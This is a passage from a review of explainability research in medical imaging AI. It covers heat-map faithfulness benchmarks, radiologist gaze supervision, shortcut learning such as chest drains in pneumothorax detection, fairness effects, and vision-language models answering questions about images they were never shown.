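| Method | ImaGenome: IoU | Precision | Recall | VinDr-CXR: IoU | Precision | Recall |
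|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 39.3 | 99.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 100.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 80.6 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 68.9 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 43.8 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| MedFocus (the team's own) | 54.3 | 64.7 | 80.1 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 79.9 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome, and it found 99.9% of the marked area. But a method can reach that recall by marking nearly the whole X-ray. If R is the region a method marks and A is the expert's region, and R contains all of A, then

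IoU = |A ∩ R| / |A ∪ R| = |A| / |R| = precision

The two figures in the table are equal, at 39%. A box drawn around the entire image, without running any model, would get full recall and an IoU equal to the share of the image that the expert marked. ImaGenome's boxes are large, so this share is high. On VinDr-CXR, where the marked findings are much smaller, whole-image boxes score only 7.7%. A recall of 99.9% with an IoU of 39% therefore doesn't show which part of the X-ray the model used. The method comes from the same paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf as the one that topped Chung and colleagues' IoU ranking, although the two teams implemented it differently.

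The other methods did little better, even after tuning. Xiong and colleagues first used one fixed cut-off to turn heat maps into boxes, then tuned the cut-off for three of the methods on separate questions. Tuning raised the average IoU of integrated gradients from 13% to 26% and of occlusion from 20% to 26%. Gradient-weighted attention, with its all-inclusive boxes, averages about 26% over the same samples. Changing the cut-off alone can double a method's score, which is a reason to distrust any single IoU between a heat map and a clinician's region.

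MedGround-Bench is a better test of faithfulness than an expert's outline alone, because its interventions tie each region to the model's answer. But it keeps only cases in which the model depended on the area the expert had marked, so it can't distinguish a map that shows what the model used from one that merely matches the expert's marking. A program that detected disease and ignored the model could get a perfect score. The benchmark also cannot show whether a method would expose a shortcut, because the filters remove answers that depended only on a shortcut. And a map that highlights evidence outside the marked area loses points even if the model used that evidence.

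### How many answers pass the filters

The two editing filters removed nearly all the correct answers, and the last column of the table gives the share that passed both. The table covers direct answers to all 6,170 questions and includes Xiong and colleagues' separate test of Lingshu-7B, a medical model built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Model | Wrong answer | Correct, failed an edit | Correct, passed both | Passed, as share of correct |
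|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.0% | 27.8% | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.3% | 22.4% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.3% | 28.8% | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 40.2% | 56.2% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 36.7% | 58.7% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 47.0% | 43.9% | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B | 38.7% | 53.7% | 7.7% | 12.5% |

The 2.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a share of all questions, including the three quarters it answered wrongly, which never reached the editing filters. It therefore does not mean that the model used the wrong evidence in the other 97.7% of cases. Lingshu-7B's share is about twice as high, partly because it answered more questions correctly. Among correct answers only, its relative advantage is smaller, at 14.6% against 9.3%. Medical training still seems to help, since the three medical models have the highest shares in the last column.

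A correct answer can fail for reasons other than a shortcut. RadEdit may leave traces of the finding, so "yes" may still be a reasonable answer. Gurram's results with trainees support this concern, though he used different software. The evidence may also extend beyond the expert's box. For example, an enlarged heart is judged by its width relative to the chest, and Xiong and colleagues accept that their filters may exclude such cases. The background edit repaints a large part of the image twice, which could disrupt a model that had used the finding properly. The team also shrank every X-ray to 224 pixels a side, and small findings are hard to see at that size.

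Some answers probably failed the editing filters because the model did not use the marked finding. A model that tends to answer yes gets these questions right without it. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% of all its answers there passed the filters. The figures do not distinguish these cases from failed edits, so they are best read as a lower limit on how often a model used the marked finding.

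### MedFocus

Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, is itself an intervention test. Occlusion hid squares of only 8 by 8 pixels in their experiments, and hiding a small piece of a large cloudy area may hardly affect the answer. MedFocus hides whole parts of the chest instead, in four steps:

1. Software finds 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the X-ray to a normal one with known regions and then tidying the borders.
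2. It blacks out a box around one region at a time, and around four left-right pairs, such as both lungs.
3. For each box, it measures how much less probable the model's original answer has become.
4. It reports the region or pair with the largest drop. If no box has much effect, it reports the whole image.

The drop for a region c is a sum over the words, or pieces of words, in the model's answer:

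Δ(c) = Σₜ max( 0, log p(yₜ | original) − log p(yₜ | c hidden) )

Here yₜ is the t-th piece of the answer, and each probability also depends on the question and the earlier pieces. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9, and hiding the left lung lowers this to 0.3. Then Δ is log 3, or about 1.1, and the answer keeps a third of its probability. MedFocus falls back to the whole image if the answer keeps at least 75% of its probability by this measure no matter which box is hidden.

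MedFocus reached an IoU of 54% on ImaGenome, well ahead of the other methods, and 53% when the models reasoned step by step. It had an advantage on this dataset because its 11 regions come from ImaGenome, whose experts tied findings to the same parts of the chest.

As a control, Xiong and colleagues also hid a box of the same size elsewhere in the image. The original answer then had an average probability of 0.57, compared with 0.22 when they hid the region MedFocus had chosen. This gap is consistent with the model having used the chosen region, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. MedFocus had chosen that region because hiding it lowered the probability most, so a control box was likely to have less effect.

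Replacing the black boxes with realistic repainting lowered the average IoU from 38% to 32%, even though the boxes look nothing like a real X-ray. Repainting may have left some evidence behind, or black boxes may favour the large regions that experts tend to mark. An overlap score cannot distinguish between these explanations.

On VinDr-CXR, the IoU of MedFocus was only 14.9%, barely above the 13.6% for occlusion. The expert's boxes in this dataset cover less than a tenth of the image on average, and MedFocus cannot point to anything smaller than one of its regions. It usually highlighted a lung, which contains most findings (recall 80%) but also a lot of healthy tissue (precision 16%). Xiong and colleagues suggest adding smaller regions, which would require software that outlines them reliably. Until then, MedFocus can help to show whether an answer depended on the left lung or the heart,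 but not whether it depended on the nodule a radiologist looked at.

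## Does a closer match make a model more accurate, robust or fair?

Training a model to use the regions that experts mark can make it more accurate, particularly when the training data are scarce or contain a strong shortcut. But accuracy often improves without a closer match between the model's heat map and the experts' regions. Studies that use recorded gaze also lack some of the controls needed to show whether the gaze itself caused the gain.

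The two most informative studies used annotations or simple masks, not gaze. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) planted shortcuts in chest X-ray data. In *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared how well chest X-ray models served different groups of patients. Five other studies used recorded gaze. One built a transformer to avoid shortcuts, two gave a model the gaze as an extra input, one used gaze to pair similar images, and one used average gaze maps to choose slices of a CT scan. All the images are of the chest, except for mammograms and dental X-rays in two of the gaze studies.

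### Penalising evidence outside a mask

Viviano and colleagues tested the common assumption that if a network works well on new data, it relies on the anatomy a doctor would use and its heat map shows this. If so, training that improves either accuracy or the heat map should also improve the other. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, with several methods that use masks, only during training, to mark the relevant part of each image.

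One of these methods, GradMask, penalises sensitivity to pixels outside the mask:

L = L_cls + λ · ‖ (1 − m) · ∂|y₁ − y₀| / ∂x ‖

Here x is the image, y₁ and y₀ are the network's scores for disease and no disease, and m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Suppose only two pixels outside the mask affect the difference between the scores, with gradients of 0.3 and 0.4. The penalty before weighting is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, however large the gradients inside the mask are. Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), an older method, penalises a similar gradient. Because both methods rely on gradients, they may barely penalise a network for depending on a metal token if making the token slightly brighter hardly changes the score.

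ActDiff, the team's own method, doesn't use a heat map. It compares what the network computes from two versions of each image:

L = L_cls + λ · ‖ h(x) − h(x̃) ‖

Here x̃ is the image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and h is the network's internal summary of an image, which it uses to make the final classification. If a token outside the mask affects that summary, the original and shuffled images give different summaries and the loss rises. An adversarial method with the same aim trains a second network to distinguish the two kinds of summary, and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable. As a simple comparison, the team also trained a network only on images with shuffled backgrounds and tested it on whole images.

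Viviano and colleagues then built two sets of chest X-rays in which a shortcut was linked to disease in training and to its absence at test. In the enlarged-heart set, the shortcut was the hospital. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 10% from NIH, while most healthy patients came from NIH. The test set reversed this. A network that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.90 on the training pattern and 0.10 at test. In the pneumonia set, the shortcut was the X-ray view, meaning whether the beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front.

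Without a shortcut, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.93 for an enlarged heart and 0.76 for pneumonia. The table shows the results with shortcuts, averaged over ten runs. IoU measures the overlap between the mask and the brightest part of a gradient map.

| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled backgrounds only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
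| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The pneumonia results contradict the assumption that a closer match makes a model more accurate. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the IoU fell from 0.10 to 0.08. GradMask raised the IoU to 0.17, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. The ordinary network trained without the shortcut had the same IoU as GradMask but an AUC of 0.76, so the IoU did not indicate which of the two models worked.

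The improvement in GradMask's map may also be smaller than it appears. When the team measured the IoU with occlusion instead of gradients, it was 0.08 with both ordinary training and GradMask. As in Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing experiments, the training improved the kind of map it acted on more than other kinds.

ActDiff's result is harder to explain. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern from inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. The map would then highlight areas outside the boxes even if the network no longer relied on the view. They also point out that a mask cannot remove a misleading clue inside it, and the view probably changes how the lungs look too.

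In detecting an enlarged heart, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the IoU, and the IoU also rose when measured with occlusion. But the AUC gains of 0.03 and 0.04 are smaller than the ordinary network's standard deviation between runs (0.05). The mask was a circle that hid the edges of the image, so the higher IoU shows that the map moved away from the edges, but not necessarily onto the heart. Training on shuffled backgrounds gave the highest AUC but slightly lowered the IoU.

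These methods can also make a model worse when there is no shortcut to remove. On the pneumonia data without the view shortcut, none of them beat ordinary training. ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, while GradMask and RRR lowered it by only 0.01. The gains with a shortcut may also be smaller in practice, because the team tuned every method on validation data in which the shortcut was already reversed, and a hospital that doesn't know about its shortcut could not tune this way.

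Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and extreme shortcuts, and they don't rule out a closer relationship between maps and accuracy in other settings. In their own experiment with artificial images, where the network had to count crosses and a box in the corner gave away the answer, networks with better maps also tended to be more accurate.

### A transformer guided by gaze

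Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, used gaze to steer a model away from shortcuts. Their transformer keeps the 49 of an image's 196 patches that received the most gaze and blanks out the rest. It adds the original patches back just before the last layer to preserve some context, so information from places the radiologist ignored can still reach the classifier.

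On mammograms, the transformer's accuracy rose from 83.1% without gaze data to 92.8% with it. The test set had only about 83 samples, so the gain represents about eight more correct classifications. The team also split the data by sample, not by patient, and the collection has 410 images of 115 patients, so some patients may appear in both the training and test sets. An ordinary ResNet-50 without gaze data reached 91.6%. Gaze data evidently helped a small transformer that had too little training data, but it gave little advantage over a network that worked better with the small dataset.

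The chest X-ray task was to detect a pneumothorax. Accuracy rose from 81.2% to 85.6%, but the AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.741. The AUC is more informative because about 77% of the X-rays show no pneumothorax, so a model could reach 77% accuracy by never reporting one.

As a control, Ma and colleagues chose the patches from the model's own Grad-CAM map instead of the radiologist's gaze. Accuracy on mammograms stayed at 83.1%, so the gaze supplied information that the model's map did not. How they used the gaze also mattered. When they kept a single block of 49 patches around the most viewed spot, accuracy fell to 79.5%, lower than without gaze.

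Their paper also retests gaze supervision on a small scale. The team shares several members with the *Follow My Eye* project on knee X-rays, and it applied that project's method to the mammograms and chest X-rays with three sizes of ResNet. Compared with the same network trained without gaze data, accuracy rose in three of the six cases and fell in the other three, never by more than 2.4 percentage points. This suggests that the gains on knee X-rays do not carry over reliably to other images.

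The evidence that the transformer avoids shortcuts is weak. Ma and colleagues judged by eye that gaze had clearly improved 264 of 410 Grad-CAM maps. But blanking out the patches that radiologists ignored could easily move the map without making the model more robust, and Viviano and colleagues' results show that a map can be a poor guide to robustness. A stronger test would use images from another hospital, or a test set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the disease.

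### Other uses of gaze

Models that take gaze as an input show modest and uneven gains. Beckmann and Risse trained their chest X-ray model five times with gaze and five times without. On a set with three diagnoses, average accuracy rose from 81.5% without gaze to 84.1% with the better of their two designs, and on REFLACX it rose from 64.9% to 70.1%. On a pneumothorax set it rose from 86.3% to 86.4% at best. Gaze helped more when they replaced their image network with one trained only on everyday photographs. With that network, adding gaze raised accuracy on the three diagnoses from 64.5% to 72.9%.

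They also trained a model on the radiologists' gaze alone. It chose correctly among the three diagnoses 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The eye movements evidently contained some information about the radiologists' opinions.

Beckmann and Risse also explain why GazeGNN, the rival model, scored so much lower when they tested it. Its developers had stopped training at the point where it did best on the test images. Beckmann and Risse got 82.9% accuracy when they did the same, close to the published figure, but only 71.0% when they chose the stopping point using separate validation images. Stopping at the best test result would have raised their own model's accuracy by almost 4 points. Both differences are larger than the 2.6 points that gaze added on this dataset.

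The choice of network can matter as much as the gaze. In *Eye-Guided Multimodal Fusion*, Moradizeyveh, Hanif and colleagues (2025) added gaze maps to REFLACX images. The F1 score of a ResNet-50 rose from 0.535 to 0.613, but that of a ResNet-18 rose only from 0.527 to 0.529. They report that the overlap between Grad-CAM and expert regions also rose, from 0.56 to 0.61. Accuracy and the match improved together here, but the result rests on a single split of the data.

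Gaze can also help when no one tries to make a map match it. *Mining Gaze for Contrastive Learning toward Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it in contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to give similar internal summaries to images that belong together. Normally these are two altered copies of the same image. Zhao and colleagues also paired different images if the radiologist had viewed them in a similar way.

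Pairing mammograms by gaze raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 86.0% to 87.6% and its AUC from 0.880 to 0.938. Pairing them by diagnosis instead gave 85.1% and 0.890, so the gaze data seem to have contained information that the labels lacked. On dental X-rays, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 67.5%, but about 66% of those images are abnormal, so labelling every image "abnormal" would be nearly as accurate. The method never compares a heat map with gaze, so even its clearest gains are not evidence that a closer match helps.

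Duan and colleagues found 41 studies that combined eye tracking with deep learning. They could not calculate an average gain because the studies' tasks, models, datasets and evaluation methods varied too much. An average would also be hard to interpret if many of the studies had stopping rules like GazeGNN's.

### Average gaze maps on CT scans

In *XGLASS*, Glöckler and Ropinski (2026) made one of the most useful comparisons between gaze and other location data. Their model ranks 240 horizontal slices of a chest CT scan by how likely each is to show a given disease. For each of six diseases, they built an average gaze map from the moments when REFLACX radiologists were naming that disease. They blended the map, in red, into a front view computed from the scan. The table shows the share of 316 test cases in which at least one of the ten top-ranked slices contained the disease.

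| Information used | Disease found within ten slices |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 46.8% |
| Scan and average gaze map | 56.3% |
| Scan and average location of the disease, from annotations | 53.5% |
| Average gaze map only | 26.3% |
| Average location only | 45.3% |
| None (slices chosen at random) | 49.1% |

Random choice does surprisingly well, probably because ten scattered slices cover more of the chest than ten neighbouring ones.

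Some of the 9.5-point gain over the scan alone comes from identifying the disease to look for, because each gaze map includes that information and the scan-only input doesn't. Replacing the gaze maps with an arbitrary symbol for each disease, with no information about location, would show how much of the gain comes from identifying the disease.

The gaze map led the annotation map by nine cases out of 316, but was very slightly behind it within the top five slices. Glöckler and Ropinski had tuned the blending for the gaze map. With other strengths of red, the gaze version found the disease in 50.6% to 52.8% of cases. With green instead of red, it found the disease in only 45.9%, fewer than without gaze. The annotation map might have done as well as the gaze map with the same amount of tuning.

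They also flipped the gaze maps from left to right at test, and the result stayed at 56.3%. This shows that the model does not need precise maps, but the test is mild because flipping does not change height, which is all that matters for choosing a horizontal slice. Using the map of a different disease would be a harder test.

### Fairness and random targets

A medical model is unfair if it works much better for some patient groups than others. One possible cause is a shortcut that works well for one group and badly for another, so guiding the model to the disease itself might narrow the gap. Luo and colleagues tested this with expert annotations of lung nodules and masses, fluid around the lungs, and fluid in the lungs (edema).

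Their model takes a chest X-ray and the name of a finding, and its attention map shows which parts of the image it links to that name. Training adds a penalty for poor overlap between this map and the region the expert marked, but only on images that show the finding. The team compared five levels of alignment, with the number of annotated images equal to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the size of the normal training set, and repeated each experiment five times. They tested the models on two outside collections, the American CheXpert and, for nodules, a Japanese set of 247 X-rays.

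On these outside images, the aligned models did better than the unaligned one for all three findings. This is the best evidence for guidance, because a model that relied on quirks of the training hospitals should have lost accuracy on the new images.

The fairness results are more mixed. Luo and colleagues compared the model's accuracy, AUC, sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and F1 score between men and women, and between younger and older patients. The gaps between groups tended to narrow as alignment increased to 75% and widen again at 100%, which the team attributes to constraining the model too tightly.

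Luo and colleagues write that alignment improved 27 of 30 comparisons, but their table does not support that count. It has 24 fairness gaps, of which 18 narrowed and 6 widened. The other six comparisons are of the hit rate (the average pointing game score), which measures alignment rather than fairness. Even with those included, only 24 of 30 comparisons improved. Four of the gaps that widened were for nodules, where the outside test set was tiny. The other two were AUC gaps for fluid around the lung. Luo and colleagues consider the AUC gap the most relevant, and it narrowed in only three of six comparisons.

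Alignment seemed to help most when training data were scarce. With a quarter of the data, the sensitivity gap was 3.8 percentage points with alignment and 8.4 without. But the AUC gap was slightly wider with alignment, at 2.1 points compared with 1.7 without it.

The maps still matched the experts' regions poorly after alignment. Alignment raised the hit rate from 3% to 14% for edema and from 11% to 24% for fluid around the lung, so the map's highest point was still outside the expert's region in at least three quarters of the images. The models improved even though a radiologist would not find their maps convincing.

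Luo and colleagues also ran a control that most studies omit, training the model to match random shapes in random places, with new shapes in each pass through the data. This made the model less accurate, which supports the view that the better performance came from the experts' regions. But it also narrowed the fairness gaps between men and women, even though the shapes contained no medical knowledge.

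A gap between groups can narrow because the model gets worse for the group it served best. If the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.78 for men and from 0.80 to 0.76 for women, the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2. With the expert regions, overall performance rose instead of falling. Still, a narrower gap is not enough to show that human attention made the model fairer, because random attention narrowed it too.

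### Controls for a gaze study

A convincing test of gaze supervision would compare a model trained on expert gaze with the same model under these conditions:

- Shuffled gaze: each image gets the gaze map of a different patient. If this works as well, the gain does not depend on where the radiologist looked on that particular image. Random shapes, like those in Luo and colleagues' experiment, would then show whether it depends on gaze at all.
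- An average gaze map: every image gets the same map. This is a serious rival on chest X-rays, because average gaze in REFLACX matched the marked abnormalities almost as well as the gaze recorded on each image.
- Plain boxes: radiologists mark the findings on the same images. If boxes work as well, gaze may still be cheaper, but the order and duration of fixations add nothing.
- Equal tuning: the researchers try as many settings for the version without gaze as for the version with it, and never use the test images to decide when to stop.
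- Outside data: the images come from hospitals that supplied no training data, and ideally include a set in which a known shortcut no longer predicts the disease.

None of the five gaze studies used shuffled gaze or tested a model at an outside hospital. The same doubts apply to the gains reported for GazeX and for the PET/CT network in GazeXPErT. Shuffled gaze would be the easiest control to add, since it needs no new recordings and REFLACX is already public.

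## Can a model look in the right place and reason wrongly?

A model can look in the right place and still reach its answer for a bad reason. Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only where the model looked, not which feature it used there, how much weight it gave that feature, or which other diagnoses it ruled out. A radiologist's gaze map omits the same information, so the two maps can match completely even when the model and the radiologist rely on different features.

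### Two classifiers with the same heat map

Pneumothorax (air around the lung) is an example. Its main sign on an X-ray is a thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung, where it has come away from the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the tube can lie beside that line.

Suppose classifier A identifies pneumothorax from the edge of the lung and classifier B from the chest drain. On X-rays that show both features, Grad-CAM can highlight the same patch for the two classifiers because its grid is coarse. That patch may also match where radiologists look. Lee and colleagues found that, for pneumothorax, radiologists looked mainly at the tops and outer edges of the lungs, where a drain often lies.

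The numbers below are invented for illustration. The hospital tests both classifiers on 200 patients with a pneumothorax, of whom 160 have a drain.

| Pneumothoraces detected | Classifier A (lung edge) | Classifier B (drain) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a drain | 128 of 160 (80%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Patients without a drain | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All patients | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

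The two classifiers have the same overall detection rate, and their maps look the same in patients with drains. The difference shows only in patients without drains, who most need a diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet.

A finer map could separate the tube from the line, but not features that occupy the same pixels, such as a shadow in the lung and the grain that one scanner adds to it. A developer can also make a map look right without changing the model's decisions.

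### The chest-drain case

A classifier close to B has existed. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then labelled each test image by whether it showed a drain.

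The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who were already treated. A pneumothorax can kill if left untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

The drain may not explain the whole gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the X-rays with drains also had high-quality diagnostic labels, which would improve the score for that group. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a smaller gap with newly trained classifiers. In one comparison, the AUC was 0.85 for X-rays with drains and 0.77 for those without.

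The shortcut can also look like unfairness between patient groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that pneumothorax classifiers performed significantly differently for men and women, who had drains at different rates. When the researchers adjusted the test set so that equal proportions of men and women had drains, the difference was no longer significant. A hospital that saw only the original gap might have looked for an anatomical cause.

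### Does the order of fixations show reasoning?

Some researchers hope that the order in which a radiologist looks at an image can supply what a map leaves out. In *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this sequence "an observable trace of diagnostic reasoning". They argue that each look depends on what the radiologist has already seen. For example, a radiologist who finds a shadow at the base of the left lung may then check the right base for comparison.

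Their model, GazeWorld, learns to use the patches a radiologist has already looked at to predict the content of the next one. It also learns to predict the patches the radiologist never looked at. To test whether the viewing order mattered, Li and colleagues trained versions with the patches in random order or row by row. The table shows the AUC on three chest X-ray collections for models with no training for the specific task. MedCLIP is the model they started from.

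| Model | CheXpert | RSNA (pneumonia) | SIIM-ACR (pneumothorax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, before gaze training | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.562 |
| Random order | 0.523 | 0.516 | 0.551 |
| Row by row | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.535 |
| Radiologists' order | 0.581 | 0.628 | 0.643 |

The radiologists' order gave the best result on all three collections, which is the strongest evidence that gaze order contains useful information. But the artificial orders made the model worse than before, so comparing GazeWorld with them exaggerates the benefit. GazeWorld's gain over MedCLIP was between 0.015 and 0.081.

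The result also doesn't show that the useful information in the gaze sequences is the radiologists' reasoning. Radiologists may simply look at the most informative areas first. GazeWorld keeps only the first visit to each patch, so it discards the return visits a radiologist makes to compare two areas. Training on the same sequences in reverse would be a stricter control, because it would preserve the distances between successive looks while reversing the order in which the radiologist gathered evidence.

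Li and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict radiologists' scan paths from GazeWorld's features. The decoder scored 0.489 on ScanMatch, which measures how similar two sequences are, compared with 0.419 for the best earlier model. This shows that the features contain information about where radiologists tend to look next. However, a separate classifier makes the diagnosis from the features, and its diagnosis need not depend on the predicted path. The same is true of GazeX's findings and the sequence it generates.

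Even a person's gaze order is an uncertain guide to their reasoning. Lee and colleagues explain that radiologists often tell fluid in the lungs from pneumonia by comparing the two lungs, judging the size of the heart and checking the blood vessels for congestion. Two radiologists could look at all of these in the same order and reach opposite conclusions.

Psychologists have studied an easier version of this problem, inferring a person's task from their eye movements. *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements* (Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues, 2013) showed that software can do this. But *Task-dependence in scene perception* describes two teams that analysed the same dataset, only one of which could reliably infer the task. The reason for a diagnosis is much more specific than a task, so it should be harder to infer.

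There is also no good evidence that a particular viewing order leads to better diagnoses. In *Systematic viewing in radiology*, Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of students, trainees and radiologists on five normal chest X-rays. They measured how much each person's viewing order changed between images, from 0 for the same order every time to 1 for a completely different one. Radiologists averaged 0.85 and students 0.89, so the radiologists were only slightly more consistent. Among people with the same level of expertise, consistency had almost no correlation with correct answers (−0.09), although a study this small could miss a modest effect.

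In a second experiment, Kok and colleagues taught 75 medical students to view chest X-rays in a fixed order, to cover the whole image in any order, or to look at whatever caught their attention. The students who learned a fixed order did no better on a test than those who followed their attention, and the full-coverage group did worst. These results weaken the case for teaching a model a standard sequence such as ABCDEF, though a radiologist's path may still reflect reasoning about a particular patient.

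Radiologists can explain reasoning that the path of their gaze across an image can't show. The clinicians who reasoned aloud for Sharma and colleagues could explain, for instance, how they distinguished pneumonia-like consolidation from a collapsed section of lung. Such accounts can also be wrong. Kok and colleagues cite studies in which most radiologists said they used a fixed viewing order, but their eye movements did not show one.

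### Vision-language models and missing images

Vision-language models can explain their answers in words, but their attention and their explanations can both mislead. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 errors by a model answering questions about everyday photographs. In about 15% of them, the model's attention was tightly focused on the right object. In one case, it attended only to a chair but answered that there was no chair. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a similar failure in counting the legs of three-legged animals. The researchers attribute it to the model's memorised knowledge overriding the image.

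Models can also describe images they haven't been shown. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates. They sent the questions to leading models of the GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 generation without attaching any images. They used GPT-5 to classify the replies, counting a reply as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty.

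On average, the models gave mirage replies more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the team added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on the left side when asked about a brain scan that did not exist. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

The team also tested four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On one medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5% of the questions correctly with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. But random guessing among the five options would score 20%, and after subtracting that from both figures, GPT-5.1 kept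 52%.

Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answers, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from ones based on a real image. A convincing description of the left lung base is therefore not evidence that a model examined it. Asadi and colleagues claim only that accuracy and written explanations can't show when a model uses an image, not that models never use images.

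Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that a model produces mirages either by answering from the text alone or by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They also found signs of mirage behaviour when the model did have the image. On radiology questions, a simple classifier that read the internal activity of two models could identify mirage-like answers about 72–75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The team labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave much the same reply without the image. A matching reply is only indirect evidence of a mirage, because a model can use an image and still reach the answer it would have guessed.

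In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (July 2026), Zafar, Murali and colleagues used a wider range of image changes. They tested models with the real image, a blank grey image, the real image cut into shuffled squares, no image, a similar image with a different recorded answer, and a corrupted image. The table shows accuracy on 400 questions from four medical collections, which include radiology and pathology.

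| Model | Real image | Grey image | Shuffled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| The same model after training on medical images and questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL (the team's own) | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

Training on medical images and questions raised accuracy by only 2.3 points with the image, but by 20.3 points without it. The trained model was almost as accurate without the image as with it, which suggests that it had mainly learned to answer from the text. However, replacing the real image with a grey one lowered accuracy by almost as much after training (12.5 points) as before it (13 points), so the result evidently depends on what replaces the image.

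In a separate test with 500 questions per benchmark, replacing each image with a similar one lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. A model that relied on the image should have lost much more accuracy if the new image changed the correct answer. However, Zafar and colleagues only required the two images to have different recorded answers, and those answers may have been to different questions, so some swaps may have left the correct answer unchanged.

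CORAL's training rewarded it for changing its answer when the image changed in this way. The training made it more accurate but not more sensitive to this change. It gave the same answer to the real and shuffled images 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does little to prevent this. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall by

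H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. If 95% of the questions about pneumothorax have the answer "no", the uncertainty before seeing the image is about 0.29 bits, so ignoring the image adds at most 0.29 bits to the loss. If the answers were evenly split, ignoring the image could add up to 1 bit. The model also never learns to decline to answer when an image is missing or mismatched, because ordinary training data contain no such cases.

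In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported that for 46.1% of their questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. The questions covered ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. The figure includes lucky guesses by any of the five, so it doesn't measure the share of questions whose wording gives away the answer. If five models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time.

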